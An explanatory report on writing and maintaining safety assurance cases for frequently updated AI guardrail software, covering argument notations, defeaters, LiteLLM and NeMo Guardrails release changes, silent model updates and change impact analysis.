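# Writing assurance cases for AI safety software that changes every week

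## Assurance cases, and the software they are asked to cover

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Research on safety cases for advanced AI picked up only in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

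AI products rely partly on fairly ordinary software around the model to keep them safe. A guardrail checks the model's inputs or outputs and allows, blocks or alters them. A router, which vendors often call a gateway, decides which model and which checks each request passes through. A policy schema defines the format and vocabulary of a company's guardrail rules, such as the harm categories and permitted actions, and the rules themselves are stored in a policy file. Companies replace these parts often, sometimes every week, and an assurance case that was sound for one set of versions may not be sound for the next.

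### The parts of a case

A widely used definition comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. Under this definition, an assurance case has to show that a system will "operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". The case applies only to that application and environment, so a case for a chat service that adults use in English does not cover the same service inside a children's app, even if the code is unchanged.

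A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the guardrail wrongly allows at most 0.1% of harmful requests". "The guardrail works well" is too vague to count. Evidence is the factual material that an author offers for a claim, such as a test report, a log or a copy of the settings. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. For example, if a report shows that a guardrail blocked 3,000 test requests, the argument has to explain why that result supports a claim that also covers requests nobody has sent yet.

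Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, such as which list of harms and which users. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, such as "the test requests resemble what users send". Writing it down lets a reviewer find it and object.

Such an objection is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how a team should respond under Assurance 2.0, a recent method for writing cases. The team gathers evidence to refute or sustain the defeater. If the team refutes it, it drops out, but if the team sustains it, they have to change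 the argument or the system. Until then, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. A team can also accept a defeater openly as a residual doubt.

This rule is harsh if applied literally to software that changes weekly. Every new guardrail version raises the same defeater, "unless the new version behaves differently", against every claim whose evidence came from the old version. Under that rule, a case could easily be unsupported most of the time. Record-keeping helps a little. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and drew from them 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, including a link to the specific version of the system in which someone found the problem.

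### Two notations

An author can write a case in plain prose, but engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations for drawing these trees are common.

Adelard, a safety consultancy, developed the simpler notation and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim node holds the statement. Below it, an argument node describes the approach, for instance "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Below that are smaller claims or evidence nodes. An evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. Adelard treats the argument node as optional where the approach is straightforward or the readers already understand it.

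In one published AI assurance case, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues object to this omission, and they have a point, since a reader would want to know how a test can show that a risk is absent. In a guardrail's case, the argument node is also the natural place to explain why a test on last month's version should still count as evidence for the current one.

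Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), its structure includes defeaters and side claims, which state the extra justification or assumption that a step of reasoning needs. "The version we tested is the version we run" would be a side claim.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s and renames most of the parts of an assurance case. Claims become goals, which are drawn as rectangles. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the inference from lower goals to a higher one. Assumptions and justifications are ovals marked A or J, and context has its own symbol. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and a hollow-headed one means "in context of". The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can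 support itself.

In an example fragment, the goal "the guardrail wrongly allows at most 0.1% of requests for listed harms" has a solid arrow to a solution, "October test report". The goal also has hollow arrows to a context, "harm list, third edition", and to an assumption, "the test requests resemble what users send".

For changing software, the practical difference between the notations is small. GSN gives context its own element, while CAE lets the author put it inside the claim. A version number in its own box is probably easier to find and update. Neither notation makes an argument sound. GSN lays out the basis for a claim so that a reader can challenge it, and SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not establish that the claim is true.

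### Cases, audits and certificates

The assurance case is the argument. In an audit, people who should be independent of the case's author examine a system, an organisation or the case itself. A certificate is a formal statement by a body that a product or company met a set of requirements when that body assessed it.

Safety cases, certification and audits often turn up in the same project. Gohar and colleagues write that regulators review safety cases as part of certification, and that audits reveal gaps in the argument and check its assumptions. An AI company can also fill similar roles without a regulator. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a writer who sends the case to a red team, whose job is to attack it. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Buhl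 and colleagues expect cases to be most useful for internal decisions like these, at least at first.

An assurance case can be updated as the product changes, if somebody maintains it, whereas an audit report describes what the auditors found at the time and the text of a certificate stays the same. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired, and they criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. If nobody has opened a guardrail's case for several versions, it is close to becoming such an exercise. Certification can also respond to changes in the product. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work in which monitoring of the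 live system triggers new evidence and a renewed safety evaluation. How far AI laws and certificates allow for this is a separate question.

### What happens to one request

LiteLLM, an open-source router, makes a convenient example because its documentation spells out each step. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM* describes it as a proxy that puts a single interface in front of many model providers. With a guardrail in place, one message travels like this:

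1. The application sends the user's message to the router.
2. The router works out from the policy file which guardrails apply. Under LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* this can depend on the team, the access key, a tag or the model.
3. The router extracts the text and any images and sends them to the guardrail, in the format that LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* lays down.
4. The guardrail returns one of three verdicts: block, no action, or go ahead with modified content.
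5. The router enforces the verdict. After a block, LiteLLM returns an error. In the gateway that NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture* describes, the user gets a refusal at once and the main model never receives the message.
6. If the request goes ahead, the model answers, and the router runs the answer through any output checks that the company has configured.

Some products run checks at more points. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the company's NeMo Guardrails library can check the user's message, the documents the system retrieves to help with the answer, the course of the dialogue, any tools the system uses, and finally the reply.

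A LiteLLM policy has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a set of requests, so a policy can be complete and correct but apply to no requests. Systems also differ in the verdicts they support. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a schema for AI agents (systems that call tools and carry out tasks), defines eight points at which a check can run and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. LiteLLM's guardrail interface has no direct counterpart to "warn" or "escalate", so a company that moves its rules from Microsoft's schema to LiteLLM has to decide how to translate those two verdicts.

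In some guardrails, the policy text is also part of the detector. The models described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take the developer's written policy as input each time they classify a message, so editing one sentence of the policy can change what they block without any new software.

When the guardrail does not answer, the router can refuse the request (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). LiteLLM's generic interface fails closed by default, but two settings can change that. One lets requests through only when the router cannot reach the guardrail. The other lets them through after any error, including a garbled reply, and LiteLLM warns that this is a complete bypass on failure.

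### Why the parts keep changing

New attacks are the most obvious reason that safety software changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a production guardrail, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, through six rounds of updates. A round could start in response to a new form of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering what it should refuse) or a category of harm that the guardrail did not cover. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its knowledge bases. Its behaviour can therefore change without anyone publishing a new software version, and a company that tracks its guardrail by version number alone could miss the change.

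An update can also make a guardrail worse. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns of catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new threat degrades detection of old ones. It proposes training a separate expert model for the new threat, freezing the existing experts, and updating only the component that sends each input to an expert. This protects the existing experts, but an input that used to reach the right one might now go to the new one, so old test results may no longer hold for the whole guardrail.

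Switching to a new AI model can also change which safeguards apply. A LiteLLM policy can select models by name, and one example in the documentation uses a pattern that matches gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. If a company switches to a model whose name does not fit the pattern, the policy's strict content filter stops applying until someone edits the rule, even if the filter itself is unchanged.

Some updates are bug fixes that anyone would want. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* describes a small configuration mistake that, on older versions, left the router serving traffic normally while the company's custom checks never ran, with no error and nothing in the logs. Newer versions stop with an error when they load the faulty configuration. Other updates have drawbacks as well as benefits. Since version 1.103.0, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, guardrails on one interface also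 scan the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends with the user's message. This improves coverage, but a strict filter can now block a request even when the user's own words are harmless.

### A chat service and its four claims

A fictional company runs a chat service for the public. Its assurance case follows the general structure of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The top claim in that paper's case is that, with the safeguards in place, an AI assistant poses no more than a set level of risk, measured as expected large-scale harm. To support this claim, the developer has a red team try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how many succeed relative to the time each member spends.

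The chat service has a more modest top claim, which is that when adults use the service in English, at most one in 1,000 requests for any of 12 listed kinds of harm gets past the safeguards. The claim doesn't cover how much damage a successful request does in the world. Leaving that out makes the case much easier to write, and is probably wise, given that Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system, or how to specify its top claim.

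The top claim rests on four others. The company collected the evidence in the first week of October.

| Claim | Evidence | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| C1: every request passes through the guardrail | Firewall rules that let only the router contact the model provider; seven days of response records, all listing the guardrail | Router 2.8, policy file 37 |
| C2: the guardrail's miss rate is at most 0.1% on listed harms | 3,000 harmful test requests across the 12 harms, with no misses | Guardrail 4.2, blocking threshold 0.80 |
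| C3: the policy file covers every listed harm and assigns it an action | A script that compares the harm list with the file; a query to the router for the rules in force | Policy file 37, harm list edition 3 |
| C4: the system fails closed | A test in which engineers cut the connection to the guardrail, delayed its replies and corrupted them; the router refused all 400 requests | Router 2.8, guardrail 4.2 |

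If all four hold, the top claim more or less follows. Every request goes through a check that misses at most one listed harm in 1,000, the file assigns an action to each harm, and a broken check leads to a refusal. The case doesn't cover unlisted kinds of harm.

The evidence for C1 must show that requests cannot bypass the guardrail. NeuralTrust's documentation notes that traffic sent straight to a provider bypasses its guardrail, which is why the evidence includes firewall rules. The response records are useful because the fictional router, like LiteLLM, lists the guardrails that ran. But "passes through" needs a definition. The integration described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* does not scan the tool descriptions that can accompany a request. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, some checks on streamed replies run only after the user has received the whole text, so they can log a problem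 but cannot stop it. The company therefore counts a request as passing through only if the router sends all of its text to the guardrail and has a verdict before it calls the model.

C2 depends on some arithmetic. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no misses in 3,000 requests would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make that chance smaller. So a run with no misses supports "at most 0.1%" at the usual 95% confidence level, provided that the test requests are independent random draws from the harmful requests the service will face. That condition is much less certain than the arithmetic, because attackers try variations until something works instead of drawing requests at random.

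C3 is the quickest to check, since a script can compare two lists in seconds. But the script reads only the file, and a policy has no effect until someone attaches it, so the company also queries the router. C4 can be the most fragile of the four, because in a router like LiteLLM, changing one line in the settings is enough to make it false.

### October's evidence and November's claims

By 2 November the company is running guardrail 4.4, router 2.9 and policy file 41. The October evidence is still true, and guardrail 4.2 did block those 3,000 requests. But C2 refers only to "the guardrail", without specifying version 4.2. A manager who reads it on 2 November to decide whether the service should stay up will take that to mean the guardrail now handling traffic.

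*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) counts an evaluation as assurance evidence only when someone ties it to a claim of limited scope, a configuration, a time window and an intended decision. By that standard, the October test is so far evidence only about guardrail 4.2 at a threshold of 0.80. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a validity period and calls for a review when the period ends or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. It does not require the company to rerun every test continuously. But a guardrail that changes weekly will nearly always change before the period ends, so its evidence will need review every week whatever period the author chose.

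The company could rewrite C2 to name version 4.2. The evidence would then support the claim, but the claim would be about software no longer in use. If the company leaves C2 unchanged, the case needs a further claim that guardrail 4.4 also misses no more than 0.1% of listed harms. Nobody has written that claim down, and no October test supports it.

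## What changes from one release to the next

In the chat service example, the company advanced its guardrail by two versions in a month, its router by one and its policy file by four. Some real products change faster.

### How often new versions arrive

LiteLLM publishes a stable release of its router every Tuesday. According to LiteLLM's *Release Cycle*, developers freeze the code early on Monday and test it that day. On Tuesday morning they publish a release candidate, a version they expect to become final, and early users get about a week to report problems. The candidate becomes the stable release the next Tuesday. Until November 2026, the release day was Saturday.

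LiteLLM seems to be keeping to its weekly release schedule. According to the incident reports in its *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026), customers were running version 1.91.0 on 4 July and version 1.100.0 became stable on 5 September, which is nine new versions in nine weeks.

Anyone who maintains an assurance case can use the week between the candidate and the stable release to rerun their tests before the new version handles real traffic. LiteLLM keeps the two versions identical unless it adds a fix in between. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release notes list one change made after the candidate, so somebody has to compare the two versions before treating a test of the candidate as evidence about the stable release.

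A week of testing also misses faults. Between 7 and 9 September, routers running 1.100.0 at one large customer repeatedly ran out of memory, and thousands of requests failed. The fault appeared only when a model provider kept failing and the router also lost contact with Redis, a separate data store. LiteLLM admits that a developer had already fixed the underlying problem on 3 September, but nobody copied the fix into 1.100.0 before it became stable on 5 September.

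LiteLLM also limits how long it supports each version. In June 2026 it announced that from the 29th it would actively support only the four most recent minor lines. A minor line is a version such as 1.100 and its later fixes, such as 1.100.1. With a new line every week, each one would lose support about four weeks after its release. A company that stayed on one router version for a quarter to preserve its evidence would therefore get no security fixes for most of that time.

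In November LiteLLM ran a one-month trial of a long-term support line, meaning a version that keeps receiving fixes after newer ones appear (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). It paused the four-line policy during the trial. A long-term support line could matter more to an assurance case than any single feature, since a company could keep one router version, and the evidence about it, for longer. But a one-month trial can't show how well LiteLLM would maintain an old version over a year.

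NVIDIA releases new versions of its NeMo Guardrails library less often. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's public release list, dates version 0.17.0 to 9 October 2025 and version 0.22.0 to 22 May 2026. That is five new versions in 225 days, or about one every six weeks. The gap between versions grew from four weeks to ten over that period.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks the actions of AI agents against a company's rules, has changed in larger steps than the router, where a weekly release may not affect any claim in a case. Microsoft launched the toolkit on 2 April with support for rules in YAML, Rego and Cedar (*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026). It later announced that the next version would adopt the Agent Control Specification as its policy language, which could affect every rule a company has written. Rego rules have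 a clear place in the new specification, but a company with rules in YAML or Cedar would want to check whether they carry over.

The models behind the router change too. In September 2026, LiteLLM (2026) published 12 posts announcing same-day support for new models. GPT-6 Sol arrived on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

LiteLLM changes every week, but NeMo Guardrails does not. Most products that combine several such parts probably do, because it will be rare for none of the parts to change in a given week. Companies can skip releases, but support windows and the need for security fixes limit how long they can wait.

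### Eight kinds of change

A release can alter a safeguard in several ways, and they differ in how likely anyone is to notice. This classification covers the cases that matter most for an assurance case:

| Kind of change | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|
| Interface | The calls, settings or formats that other software uses |
| Default setting | A value that applies when nobody has chosen one |
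| Decision rule | What the software allows, and for whom |
| Failure behaviour | What happens when a check cannot run |
| Underlying model | The AI model that a guardrail uses to judge text |
| Harm categories | The list of harms, or the codes that stand for them |
| Routing | Which model and which checks a request goes to |
| Upstream provider | Something at the company that supplies the model, or in its software |

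Interface changes are usually the easiest to notice. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Guardrails 0.22.0 say that the library no longer installs LangChain, a general toolkit for connecting programs to AI models. Most older configurations still work, but some need rewriting, and companies that use certain model providers have to install the missing parts themselves. LiteLLM 1.100.0 deleted a function for counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A program that tries to load the function now stops with an error, which is annoying but fairly safe because the engineers find out immediately.

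Another, less obvious interface change in 1.100.0 affects the evidence rather than the safeguard. Administrators can download usage logs from an address on the router. The download used to include every row, which could freeze the router when the table was large, but it now includes only the 10,000 most recent. LiteLLM adds a marker to any response it cuts short, but a script written before the change won't check for the marker. Suppose the chat service had used this download to show that a guardrail ran on every request for seven days. After the upgrade, the same script might cover only the last few hours and still report that the guardrail ran on every request for all seven days.

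A changed default setting produces no error. The software LiteLLM uses to contact Cerebras, a model provider, previously retried failed requests twice. Since version 1.100.0, it does not retry unless the company configures it to. A company that never touched the setting will see more failures during short outages, even though its own files are unchanged. Some new defaults are helpful. For example, LiteLLM's *v1.99.0* release turned on audit logging for paying enterprise customers who had not made a choice. A new default affects only the companies that never chose a value, and they are also the least likely to have written a claim about the setting.

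Decision rules can change and then change back. In version 1.94.0, LiteLLM began to apply a user's personal spending limit on top of the team's limit. Version 1.95.0 removed that rule, along with the setting that let companies opt out of it. A company that installed every version went through both changes, while one that skipped 1.94.0 never saw a change. Rules that have nothing to do with budgets could change in the same way.

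A more serious case involves LiteLLM's toolsets, which are lists that administrators give a team to set which tools its agents may call. Before version 1.100.0, the router ignored toolsets attached to teams, organisations or internal users, and the agents could call every tool on the servers they had access to. An assurance case that claimed "agents on this team can call only the listed tools" would have been false, even though the settings appeared to support it. The upgrade made the claim true, but it also removed tools that some agents had been using, which could break a working product.

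Failure behaviour often changes through a new option. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release in April 2026 added a setting that lets a request continue when a guardrail fails, with a note in the log, instead of returning an error. LiteLLM recommends it for guardrails where availability matters more than enforcement. An administrator can now make the chat service's fourth claim (that the system fails closed) false by turning this setting on, though installing the release does not do so by itself. NeMo Guardrails 0.24.0 became stricter, and no longer counts a safety model's reply as a pass when the library cannot read it.

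A new underlying model can replace most of a guardrail's learned behavior. Version 0.20.0 of NeMo Guardrails added support for multilingual safety models such as Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, and the ability to refuse in the user's language, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Each company decides whether to use such a model, and a company that switches needs to measure its guardrail's miss rate again. The surrounding software also has to parse the new model's replies correctly. The *Release Notes* report that patch 0.24.1 fixed how the library parses replies from Nemotron 3.5.

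Harm categories change less often, but the effects can be confusing. For example, the first version of Llama Guard, a family of open guardrail models from Meta, had six categories in December 2023. Llama Guard 2 had 11 in April 2024, and Llama Guard 3 had 14 that July, after Meta added defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters. Each category has a code, and Meta put defamation in the middle of the list. As a result, S5 changed from "specialized advice" to "defamation", and the categories that had been S5 to S11 became S6 to S12.

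If a policy file assigns an action to each Llama Guard 2 code, a script that looks for codes without an action would report S12, S13 and S14 after an upgrade to Llama Guard 3. The script would pass once somebody added the three missing lines, but the seven older lines for S5 to S11 would now apply to the wrong harms. If the company had chosen to block hate speech and only log privacy violations, for instance, some of those choices would now apply to neighbouring categories. The evidence for the chat service's third claim, that the policy file covers every listed harm, comes from a script like this one.

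Routing changes can alter which checks a request goes through, even if nobody has edited the checks. LiteLLM's complexity router sends each request to a cheaper or a stronger model, depending on how difficult the request looks. Version 1.100.0 lets administrators edit all the difficulty levels. Changing a level moves some requests to a different model, and those requests may then go through different checks because a LiteLLM policy can select models by name.

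A change at an upstream provider can combine with a change in the router to cause a fault. By July 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and its newer models had begun to use system messages, which carry standing instructions, in a new and poorly documented way. LiteLLM 1.91.0 rearranged those messages on one route to Amazon's cloud service. This disrupted prompt caching, which saves money by reusing work on text that the model has already processed. For customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that used the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM found no errors in the answers, so a test of answer quality would have passed, and the higher bill was one of the few signs of the problem.

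### What a version number promises

Semantic versioning is a convention for numbering releases by the kind of change they contain. A version number has three parts, as in 1.100.2. Developers raise the last part for a bug fix (a patch release), the middle part for a new feature that leaves existing uses working (a minor release), and the first part for a change that breaks existing uses (a major release).

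The convention covers only the public interface, meaning the functions, settings and formats that the developers have told others to rely on. It also allows anything to change at any time in young software, while the first part of the version number is still 0. NeMo Guardrails is at 0.24, and the manifest in Microsoft's announcement uses version 0.3.1-beta of the Agent Control Specification, so the convention doesn't guarantee that the next release of either will be compatible with the current one.

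LiteLLM moved to the convention with version 1.84.0, mostly because weekly releases had been using up the patch numbers (Jiang, 2026, *LiteLLM release versioning is changing*). If version 1.83.3 needed an urgent fix, the next number, 1.83.4, already belonged to the following week's release. LiteLLM now increases the middle number for each weekly release and keeps the last number for urgent fixes. An engineer who sees a jump from 1.99 to 1.100 can infer that a week has passed, but not much about how large the changes are.

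LiteLLM describes the features in its weekly minor releases as backward compatible and reserves breaking changes for major versions. But the release notes for two minor releases, 1.99.0 and 1.95.0, each have a section headed "Breaking Changes", and the notes for 1.100.0 open with seven changes that could disrupt an existing setup. These include the deleted function, the new retry default, the shortened logs and the enforcement of toolsets. LiteLLM also deleted a setting for calculating savings, and the router no longer loads a configuration if any of 43 routing settings is in the wrong place.

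Some of these changes hardly matter. LiteLLM removed one field that had appeared only in release candidates, and the misplaced settings had never worked. A developer could reasonably describe most of the seven changes as bug fixes. But a bug fix still changes behaviour, and users may have come to depend on the bug, as with agents that used tools outside their toolset.

Semantic versioning covers only whether programs remain compatible. Even a developer who follows it perfectly need not report a change in how often the software misses harmful requests, which is the information an assurance case needs most. Suppose a vendor retrains a guardrail and the new model misses three times as many harmful requests. The vendor can still call the release a patch, because the guardrail takes the same input and returns the same three verdicts in the same format.

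For an assurance case, it helps to define a breaking release broadly, as a new version under which configurations, calls or results that worked before no longer work or no longer mean the same thing. LiteLLM 1.100.0 is one by this definition, at least for companies that use toolsets. Llama Guard 3 is one for anybody whose policy file uses the old codes. The retrained guardrail is also one, whatever version number its vendor gives it.

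Liu and colleagues propose basing version numbers on behaviour instead, using behavioural fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how a model performs across a set of tasks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe two problems with this proposal. A company can use the method only if it controls the versions of the model, and a summary over many tasks may miss the one behaviour that a particular application needs. They also cite earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues, who found that a new model can be better on average and still fail at individual tasks that the old one handled. A guardrail update that lowers the overall miss rate could therefore raise it for one of the chat service's 12 harms.

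A version number also doesn't always identify a single piece of code. LiteLLM distributes its router both as a Python package and as a Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle. For 1.99.0, it built the two from different states of the code. LiteLLM expected them to work the same way, which is probably right, but a test would be stronger evidence.

A much worse incident happened on 21 October 2026. Attackers got into LiteLLM's release system, which then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing software that stole credentials. The signature was valid, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. One clue was that the version came out on a Wednesday, while scheduled stable releases at the time came out on Saturdays. The company withdrew it and has since changed how it signs releases. A company that installs each release within hours gets security fixes sooner but has less time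 to hear about problems like this one.

### Changes without a version number

Some changes reach a product without anyone installing anything. LiteLLM's router keeps a list of models and prices, called the cost map, which it can reload while running. In February 2026, LiteLLM added a new Claude model to the map. For about three hours, routers with a rule allowing "all Anthropic models" rejected requests to the new model, because reloading the map did not update a second list that the rule relied on. The router erred on the side of safety this time, but a data file update had changed which requests it would accept while the software version stayed the same.

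A company that uses a hosted model sends requests to an address, and the provider can change the model, its safety policies or the servers behind it without changing the address. Chishti and colleagues call these silent updates and argue that companies should treat them as changes to a supplier's product and test for them.

The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that would run directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a drop without any version change, which is only partly right. OpenAI had given the two models dated names, but it switched programs that specified only "gpt-4" from the March model to the June one.

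Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the result was not evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, as many people had taken it to be. The June model tended to wrap its code in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. Those marks are not valid code, so the test counted such answers as failures whether or not the code inside was correct.

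The reply explains much of the drop, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers directly really did stop working in June. The same can happen to a guardrail that relies on a hosted model for its verdicts. If the model starts adding a sentence of explanation to the word "unsafe", a router built to read a single word may fail to parse the verdict, even if the model's judgement is as good as ever.

In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unusually detailed account of its own silent changes. From 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least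 one message misrouted. Another of the three faults put stray foreign characters into some answers.

A customer would have struggled to detect the problem in its early stage. If a company sent 100 test requests a day and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one being misrouted that day would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. Even then, one odd answer among 100 would look much like a language model's normal variation. In practice the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's systems tended to keep a user on the same type of server, so one tester might have seen a run of bad answers while another saw none.

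Chishti and colleagues ran into this difficulty in a small experiment that gave 25 prompts to several Claude models and repeated each prompt three to five times. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but a single function is weak evidence, and they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. A new model, a new safety policy, a different server and chance can all produce the same failed test, and a customer who sees only the answers usually cannot tell which one did.

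## Finding which claims a change affects

For each new release, someone at the chat service has to decide which of the service's four claims the release could undermine. Engineers call this change impact analysis, which also includes deciding which earlier checks to repeat. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and software systems, requires it.

Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote the requirement that if a modification reaches back to an earlier phase of the software's safety lifecycle, the team must determine which software modules it affects and which earlier safety activities to repeat. For a new router version, the module is the router, and the activities probably include the bypass checks behind C1 and the outage test behind C4. The assurance case links those activities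 to claims, because each activity produced evidence for one.

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) reports that the standards give only general guidance on analysing the impact of a change, and that some don't clearly state when an analysis is necessary. The survey mentions the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a case where engineers handled a change in assumptions badly. Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4 but flew a different path, so the same software had to work in different conditions.

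### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out a procedure that later work still builds on. They designed it for safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce about the problems those engineers had when updating a case. The damage phase (steps 1 to 3) identifies what a change has put in doubt, and the recovery phase (steps 4 and 5) repairs it.

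1. Recognise that something has happened that could make the case invalid.
2. Identify the element of the case that it challenges, such as an item of evidence or a context.
3. Follow the arrows in the diagram to find everything else it might affect.
4. Decide how to recover.
5. Repair the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

The first step can be the hardest. Kelly and McDermid describe an alarm in British trains that warns the driver of danger. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the alarm. If it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption becomes false even though nobody has modified the train.

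Step 3 follows fixed rules. A challenge to a claim or an item of evidence casts doubt on whatever that claim or evidence supports, and on its links to its context and to anything below it. A challenge to a context spreads further, to every claim that cites that context and everything below those claims, because lower claims inherit the context of the claims above them.

Suppose 200 of the chat service's 3,000 harmful test requests turn out to be duplicates. This challenges the test report, then C2, and then the top claim. C1, C3 and C4 do not depend on the report. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be about 6% with 2,800 distinct requests, up from just under 5% with 3,000, so the evidence no longer quite supports C2.

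For step 4, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team can weaken the claim, restrict its context, or find more evidence. The chat service's team could weaken C2 to "at most 0.11%", which 2,800 requests support. But the top claim sets a limit of one in 1,000, so the weakened C2 would no longer support it. Kelly and McDermid warn about such side effects, and tell engineers to analyze each proposed repair the same way as the original change. Here it is easier to run 200 new requests.

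A new edition of the harm list would cause more work. The list is part of the context of the top claim, so the rules put all four lower claims in doubt. The rules are pessimistic by design and identify only potential effects. An engineer can clear C1 and C4 within minutes, since neither depends on which harms are listed. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording each decision that a change has no impact, with the reason, so that a later reader can check it.

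Kelly and McDermid's main example is the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool. This undermines the 2.7-second claim and may also undermine the 5-second claim above it, although the tests still support the 5-second claim by a wide margin. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair and combine it with others, build a different argument, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid favour the rerun. If it gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would rewrite the 2.7-second claim and keep the 5-second claim unchanged.

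If a company postponed repairs because its guardrail changes weekly, it would be running the service while knowing that the argument was damaged, and the next release might damage it further.

The diagram also leaves out some dependencies. If one report uses figures from another, no arrow in the argument shows it, so an engineer has to know about the connection before starting. Kelly and McDermid found that anyone working on more than a trivial example needs software support.

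### Three ways to automate the search

The simplest method compares version numbers. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose giving each item of evidence a version number and a manifest that lists every input to the evidence and that input's version. The manifest for the chat service's C2 test would list guardrail 4.2, threshold 0.80, the third edition of the harm list and the version of the test set. Claims and contexts that refer to a document or component also record its version.

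A program then looks for any input that has a later version than the one in the manifest. On 2 November it would find guardrail 4.4 and mark the C2 test as out of date. It can also find everything that used a particular input, or places where one case cites two versions of the same report. If each input has its own manifest, the program can use those to check indirect inputs too. Jaradat and Graydon point out that programmers have long used the same idea in make, a tool that rebuilds files when their sources change.

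The program lists suspect evidence without indicating whether the change matters, so a corrected spelling mistake looks the same as a retrained model. For software that changes weekly, it would mark most of the evidence most of the time. It also misses changes to any input that nobody listed. Because it looks for later versions, it would not flag the change if the company went back from guardrail 4.4 to 4.1, although no October test covered 4.1 either. Checking for any different version, not just a later one, would fix that. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tested the program when they proposed it.

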